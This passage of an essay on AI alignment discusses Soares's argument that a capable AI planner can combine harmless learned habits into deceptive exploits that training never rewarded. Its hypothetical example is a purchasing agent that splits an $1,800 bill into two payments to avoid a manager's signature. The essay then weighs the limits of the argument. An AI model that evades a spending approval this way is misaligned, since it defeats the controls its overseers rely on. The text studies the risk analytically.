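The purchasing agent could come to split bills in the same way. In training, it might earn rewards for dividing a file that exceeds an upload limit and for spreading jobs over several days when a computer is busy. Faced with an $1,800 bill, it could combine the two habits and pay $900 today and $900 tomorrow. No training step would have rewarded evading the manager's signature, but thousands may have rewarded dividing up whatever exceeds a limit.

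Backchaining can still help with failures of this kind if we ask how small steps could have produced the agent's general abilities, its knowledge of the bank and a goal that splitting the bill would serve. We then need a separate analysis of what a planner with those abilities, that knowledge and that goal would find, because the training history does not contain the exploit.

Soares thinks developers can't simply train away the ingredients of deception, because a system that couldn't combine useful ideas in new ways would be crippled. In his view, they could instead build a system whose goals deception wouldn't serve, or ensure that it never combines its ideas into a deceptive plan. He thinks the second option would take a much deeper understanding of the system's thinking than researchers expect to need. He also warns that success with a less capable system is weak evidence about a more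 capable one.

His argument shows how such a failure could happen, but not how often it would. A commenter in a related discussion reduced it to three conditions: the system has some goal, deceiving people would serve that goal, and nothing in the system prevents it from finding and carrying out the deception. The commenter considered the practical question quantitative. Helpful habits can also carry over to new situations. If training taught the purchasing agent to ask before doing anything it couldn't undo, it might ask about the $1,800 bill instead.

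### Two claims that go further

The argument supports only the claim that a planner may find some exploits that training misses. A planner can still fail to guess a well-scrambled password or miss a flaw that trial and error would find, so it is the stronger adversary only for particular kinds of flaw.

The argument also assumes that the planner has a goal that conflicts with its safeguards, and doesn't show that trained models will have such goals. Someone could accept all four premises and still expect training to produce agents that respect the spending limit, or could think conflicting goals are likely but expect these agents to be too poor at planning to find a flaw. Evidence about which flaws a system can find doesn't establish what its goals are, and both may remain unknown even if no exploit of a safeguard was recorded during training.
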